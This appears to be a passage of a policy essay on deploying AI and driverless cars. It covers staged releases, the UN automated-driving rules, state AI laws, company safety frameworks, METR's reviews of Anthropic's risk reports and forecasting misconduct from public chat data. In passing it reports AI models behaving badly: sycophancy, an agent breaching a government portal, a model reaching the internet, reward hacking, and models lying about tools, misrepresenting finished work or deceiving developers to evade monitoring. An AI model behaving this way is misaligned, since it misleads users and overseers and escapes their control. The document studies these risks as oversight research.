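A driverless taxi replaces a human driver, and researchers can compare the two by crashes per mile. A chatbot that answers a question about chest pain might replace a doctor, a search engine, a worried friend or nothing at all. Nobody records what would have happened without it, so it is hard to count either the patients it sends to hospital in time or those it wrongly reassures. Narrower uses are easier to compare with what they replace. A hospital can compare its triage tool's rankings with those of its nurses, and if the tool misses fewer urgent patients, the hospital has a good reason to start using it without waiting.

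RAND's assumption that systems improve with use is also less likely to hold for chatbots. OpenAI had plenty of user ratings for GPT-4o, but flattering answers earned higher ratings.

The largest difference is that some failures of general-purpose AI could do lasting damage on a large scale. A bad crash injures a few people, after which the company can stop its fleet. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication or reverse the theft of secrets from thousands of computers. To decide whether to wait a month, a developer could estimate four quantities:

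- B, the benefit lost by waiting
- L, the loss if an irreversible failure occurs
- p, the chance that releasing now would cause it
- d, the chance that a month's work would find the problem and prevent it

Waiting a month is worthwhile if d × p × L is greater than B, where p is the probability that releasing the system now would cause a serious loss, L is the size of that loss, d is the chance that a month's work would prevent it, and B is the benefit of having the system in use for that month. If the loss would be 1,000 times the monthly benefit and a month's work has an even chance of preventing it, the developer should wait whenever p is above 0.2%. If nobody would use the month to test the system or build safeguards, d is zero and waiting does not reduce the expected loss.

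People who disagree about AI risk may put p at one in ten or one in 100,000, and the formula can't be used to determine who is right. But it does show why the same person can sensibly favour releasing driverless cars early and delaying the release of a model that might help attack power grids.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can usually choose a *staged release*, in which gradually larger groups get the system, with conditions for widening, stopping or reversing the release. It often begins with *shadow running*, in which the system works on real cases but nobody acts on its output. The table uses invented conditions to show how the hospital might introduce its triage tool.

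| Stage | Condition for widening | Condition for stopping or going back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: nurses don't see the rankings | Over 5,000 patients, the tool ranks fewer urgent cases too low than nurses do | It repeatedly misses a kind of patient that nurses catch |
| Two wards, with a senior nurse checking every ranking | Error rate stays below 5% for two months | Any patient comes to serious harm because of a ranking |
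| Two wards, with ordinary checks | Nurses still correct most of the errors that audits find | Nurses stop overriding wrong rankings |
| Whole hospital | None | Error rate rises above 7% |

Shadow running puts no patient at risk, but it can't reveal over-reliance because nobody is relying on the tool yet, so the third stage tests for that.

Releasing a system in small stages limits the harm a fault does before engineers repair it. For example, a chatbot might have a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses, and its company might investigate after five failures and need three days for the repair. With a million uses a day, the fault causes about 100 failures a day, or about 305 before it is repaired. If only 1% of users have the new version, it causes about one failure a day. The company then takes five days to notice the fault instead of just over an hour, but only about eight failures occur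 in all.

*Rollback*, or returning to an earlier version, can shorten the three days to minutes if the company has kept that version ready and tested it. The test matters because the earlier version may have the same fault, as when OpenAI returned to GG, which was also sycophantic.

Staged release is less useful for catching failures that are rare or slow to develop. A two-week trial with 10,000 uses a day has only about a 13% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a million uses, and it will miss harm that takes two months to develop. Developers also have to measure the right things when deciding whether to widen a release, and OpenAI did not do this in its A/B test of GPT-4o, which was in effect a small stage.

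Waymo expands in stages too. In a new city, it first tests with a specialist in the car, then removes the specialist and carries only employees, then adds riders from a waiting list, and finally opens to everyone. In Houston, more than 100,000 people from the list rode between February and August 2026, when Waymo opened the service to all. The early riders choose to take part. Other people on the street don't get that choice, though the stages limit how many miles of driving they are exposed to.

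Anthropic released its most capable models in stages to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If the trend held, other models would catch up before the end of the year, so the restriction could give defenders only a temporary lead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes the public release, on 9 June, of a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

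Unlike the hospital's, this kind of stage also gives some potential targets of attacks time to prepare. Anthropic learned about the model from a small group, and organisations could use the two months to repair software, which raised d in the formula. The benefit went first to those Anthropic had chosen, and people outside the programme had to hope that its members would fix the software outsiders used.

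Stages can also begin before anyone outside the company uses a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

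OpenAI also began to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It introduced *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI lost 11 days of work on those models during the pause, far less than RAND's 20-year delay, and used the time to change its training conditions. A pause this short can help with a fault that engineers already understand, such as an open network connection, but it gives them little time to discover what else a new model might do.

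## Who must test, monitor and report?

A developer that releases a system in stages usually sets its own conditions for stopping and judges whether they have been met. Some people would leave these decisions to developers, because developers hold the data, know the system best and can correct it fastest. For example, OpenAI found its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal in its own records, while the agency that ran the portal had not noticed it.

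Critics reply that a company shouldn't grade its own work when a bad grade would delay a product. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a company that manipulated a test. Its diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and limited pollution only while a test was running. Outside researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The University of Michigan also found that Epic's sepsis model scored much lower than in Epic's own figures.

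Outsiders who check AI systems need access to the evidence and the authority to act on it. Most have only one of these, and some have neither.

### What each party can see

The table uses the hospital's triage tool as an example and assumes that the tool runs on the vendor's computers.

| Party | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training data, test results and logs | What happened to the patients |
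| Hospital | Rankings, nurses' corrections and patients' outcomes | The inside of the model, or errors at other hospitals |
| Nurses and patients | Individual mistakes | How common the mistakes are |
| Auditor | Documents, logs and tests that the developer agrees to share | Whatever the developer leaves out |
| Regulator | Required reports, and records it can demand by law | Problems that nobody recorded |
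| Independent researcher | Replies to the researcher's own questions | How people really use the tool |

Vadlamani and colleagues add that competition is making AI companies more secretive about their data and models. This pushes outsiders towards tests that use only a system's inputs and outputs. Such tests can reveal a bad answer, but they rarely show how often real users receive one or whether the company already knew.

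### The UN rules for automated driving

The most complete attempt to combine testing before release with monitoring afterwards is for cars. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved two matching sets of rules for systems that can do all the driving under stated conditions, including systems that may ask a human to take over. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the forum's minutes, lists China, the EU, Japan, Russia, the UK and the United States among those voting for Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Nobody voted against it, and three countries abstained.

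The legal force of the rules depends on the country, as Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains. In the EU, Japan and South Korea, a regulator must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it, and the second set of rules, UN Regulation No. 185, will become a binding condition of approval. The United States, Canada and China belong to a different agreement, under which each government can choose whether to adopt No. 26 into national law. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the United States almost certainly won't.

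Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. An official quoted by CTV News expects it to take effect in January 2027.

Under the rules, a manufacturer must run a *safety management system*, a set of procedures and responsibilities for controlling hazards from the first design to the last software update. Auditors inside and outside the company check it periodically. The manufacturer must test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulator is realistic enough to rely on. Regulators can ask for demonstrations or more tests.

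The manufacturer then combines this evidence in a safety case, which must show that the car poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Once the car is on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it, investigate what goes wrong and use the findings to update its list of hazards.

Suppose a manufacturer claims in its safety case that its cars stay out of closed lanes, and cites tests on 10,000 simulated closures and 100 on a test track. If one of the cars enters a closed lane on a real road, the manufacturer has to find out why the evidence was misleading. Perhaps the simulated closures always had cones and the real one had only a sign. The manufacturer would then fix the car, add closures without cones to the simulator and revise the claim. Without a safety case, it might fix the car and never check which of its other claims relied on the same simulator.

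The rules contain no numerical pass mark. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on management, the safety case and reporting than on strict tests. That is reasonable for rare harms, since a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. But two regulators could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is unreasonable.

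### What manufacturers must report, and what critics find missing

Mondaq lists five kinds of reportable event: collisions, driving outside the conditions the car was designed for, cybersecurity incidents, emergency manoeuvres and unauthorised modifications. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Each car must carry a device that records what the driving system did. The rules also require a way to disable the system remotely, and they are written for systems that don't change their driving behaviour by learning on the road. This makes test evidence easier to rely on, because the car that regulators assessed stays the same until the manufacturer updates it.

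Governments began listing faults in the rules within four months. According to documents summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK found that the definition of a "critical occurrence" was logically inconsistent, that the reporting templates classified damage in conflicting ways, and that some requirements had no matching assessment method. These faults could spoil the data. If one manufacturer counts every hard stop as an emergency manoeuvre and another counts only those that injure a passenger, a regulator can't tell which car is safer.

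The European Commission proposed measurable criteria for each class of event, a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, and an explicit link from a reported problem to a correction and a review of the car's approval. It also wants manufacturers to track warning signs such as near misses. In one test on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The data came from SHRP2, a study of human drivers, so regulators would need to check that the same signs work for driverless cars.

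Other proposals concern the moment when the car hands control back to a person. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group want a car to cancel the handover and bring itself to a safe state if the person isn't ready in time. Auto-Medienportal's *AvD begrüßt einheitliche Regelung für automatisiertes Fahren* reports that a German motorists' club similarly wants it to be clear at every moment whether the driver or the system is responsible.

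Japan raised the problem of cars in which a single AI model does everything from recognising objects to steering. Investigators may be unable to work out why such a car crashed, and a manufacturer that doesn't know the cause can't be sure it has fixed the problem. The governments and companies Japan consulted generally thought existing rules could cover these cars, but agreed that finding the cause of a crash was important.

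AAMVA (2026), the association of US officials who license drivers and register vehicles, made the strongest demands for outside scrutiny. In its comments on the draft, it asked the US government to require that safety cases be independently reviewed, summarized for the public and regularly updated based on experience. It also proposed an international database of incidents, traffic violations and software changes. Regulators could then see that a fault found twice in Phoenix had also appeared three times in Tokyo, which no local regulator would notice alone.

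For now, the United States is working on voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027. Companies there must already report crashes, and researchers have used those reports to compare Waymo with human drivers. But the companies don't need a regulator to approve a safety case first.

### Rules for other kinds of AI

For ordinary uses of AI, the monitoring requirements in the EU's AI Act come closest to the UN rules. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a "high-risk" use, so it would cover the hospital's tool. The vendor would have to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life. The hospital would also have to monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the vendor immediately about a serious incident. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from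 December 2027 for uses such as triage, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which already apply. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), they can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a *safety framework*, the document in which a company explains how it will identify and control catastrophic risks.

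California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and a shorter reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Outside check |
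|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | The vendor, after its own discovery or a customer's warning | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days after learning of it, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | Independent assessors for some products, self-assessment for most other uses |
| EU, most capable models | The developer | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |
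| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | No compulsory audit |

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

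The American laws cover much less everyday harm than the EU's. In California, critical safety incidents include a death caused by losing control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. GPT-4o's flattery of users would probably not have qualified, even though some users came to serious harm. If a California hospital's triage tool misranked patients, the hospital would have to look to other laws, such as those on medical devices.

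Short deadlines also do little to speed up detection, because they usually run from when a company learns of an incident. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline would have cut 26 days from the 29 that OpenAI took to tell the Australian government, but none from the 54 it took to find the breach. A company that doesn't monitor its systems may never learn of incidents it would have to report, so the EU's duty to monitor high-risk systems and the UN's duty to monitor cars matter at least as much as their reporting deadlines.

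### What companies have promised

Several of these laws depend on safety frameworks that companies write themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without inventing new methods.

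All 12 companies scored 10% or less on processes for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. Their frameworks mostly cover a fixed list of risks, such as biological weapons and hacking, so a company could follow its framework fully and still miss a harm that isn't on the list. Outside checks were also weak, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Many promises left companies free to act as they chose. Companies often wrote in their frameworks that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, without naming who would decide. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but a company that promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise. The law may therefore encourage companies to promise less. Auditors in Illinois could face the same difficulty if they have to judge a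 company by vague commitments.

These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company might do more or less than that. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a report on its evaluations, although it had promised to share such results. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did the assessment, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. The assessment also predates Anthropic's revised framework of February 2026. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scoring, but only someone with access to the companies could check whether the companies keep their promises.

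### What an outside reviewer could confirm

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had some of that access. In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the company's models posed a very low risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic published an internal review and a review by METR alongside it. METR has since reviewed several more of the company's reports.

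In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. One of these reviews, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR then updated its review in anticipation of changes to the report and promised another update if the published changes affected its opinion (METR, 2026).

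The most informative review so far is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

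That distinction matters for future models. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, a more capable successor with the same safeguards may not be. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the published report would have been too optimistic, which is good evidence that reviewers need to see unpublished material.

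Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting this criticism and for volunteering embarrassing facts in its August report. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists among its topics a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. But METR could not compel Anthropic to show it anything or to delay a model. A company with worse results could decline to take part, so voluntary reviews probably make the industry look better than it is.

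For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. The assessment covered one month, so it can't replace continuous monitoring, but it shows that four competitors can let the same outsider examine them.

### Testing without private data

Most researchers will never get METR's level of access. They can write their own test questions, but they don't have the private conversations that OpenAI replays to forecast how a new model will behave. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute called WildChat, a set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to share their chats.

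Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. An AI grader counted 19 kinds of misconduct, and the researchers compared these forecast rates with the rates in real use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. An outsider who sees a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies should expect that the real rate could be 3 or 30, and occasionally as high as 110.

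That is too imprecise to detect a 50% rise in a fault's rate, but it can separate common faults from rare ones. It can also reveal faults that didn't exist when people wrote the conversations. The WildChat conversations predate GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, yet replaying them produced the hacking at a rate similar to that in real use.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misconduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew more for some kinds of deception. It roughly tripled for cases in which a model concealed its uncertainty, presumably because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

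The method worked badly for the misconduct most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. Errors for six such categories were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and the sample contains few of the long tasks that people now give to agents. Outsiders therefore have the weakest evidence about the most autonomous systems.

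Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating difficult test conversations, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. An OpenAI model did the grading and might favour its own company's models. A second grader produced nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out bias. An independent group could repeat the comparison with graders from several companies.

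Only OpenAI could check how accurate the WildChat forecasts were, because doing so required the company's private data. It published only rates and comparisons, without releasing any private conversations. Other developers could do the same, and newer public collections that include agents' work would make the results more useful.

### Privacy, secrecy and the incentive not to look

Privacy is a good reason not to publish people's conversations or medical records, but outsiders can still check the system. An auditor can work on the company's own computers, read a random sample of cases with names removed, and take away only the totals. The auditor should choose the sample, because a company that picks which 200 conversations to show can hide a fault without altering any of them. Patients or users would still have to trust one more organisation, so the law needs to limit what auditors may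 read and keep.

Companies also have fair reasons for some secrecy. A full description of how a developer monitors its models could help people evade the monitoring, or help a model evade it if the description ends up in training data. METR's pilot report addressed this by stating publicly that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement tells readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions without revealing the redacted material. This works only if the reviewer sees that material and is free to object. The UN rules may need something similar. The European Commission has asked for confidentiality rules on sharing incident data, while AAMVA wants more of that data made public.

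Companies' incentive not to look for harm is harder to deal with. Mengesha argues that companies underinvest in preparing for failures because they bear the costs while the benefits are spread across society. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring for a slow psychological harm would cost a chatbot company $3 million a year and prevent $40 million of harm to users. If the company would bear only $2 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it saves $1 million by not monitoring, while society as a whole, including the company, loses $37 million.

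A fine can change this, but the amounts in the new state laws are small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. In the example, if the company were sure to be fined $1 million for failing to monitor, it would only be indifferent between monitoring and not monitoring. If regulators caught half of such failures, the fine would have to be $2 million to have the same effect.

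Harsh penalties for the faults a company reports could make things worse, because the company would then be safest finding none. Aviation's confidential reporting of near misses avoids this by protecting people who come forward. An AI regulator could treat a promptly reported fault more leniently than one that an auditor or a victim finds first, and could penalise a company for not taking the samples it had promised. Regulators can check whether samples were taken without knowing which risks exist or what failures the missing samples would have revealed.
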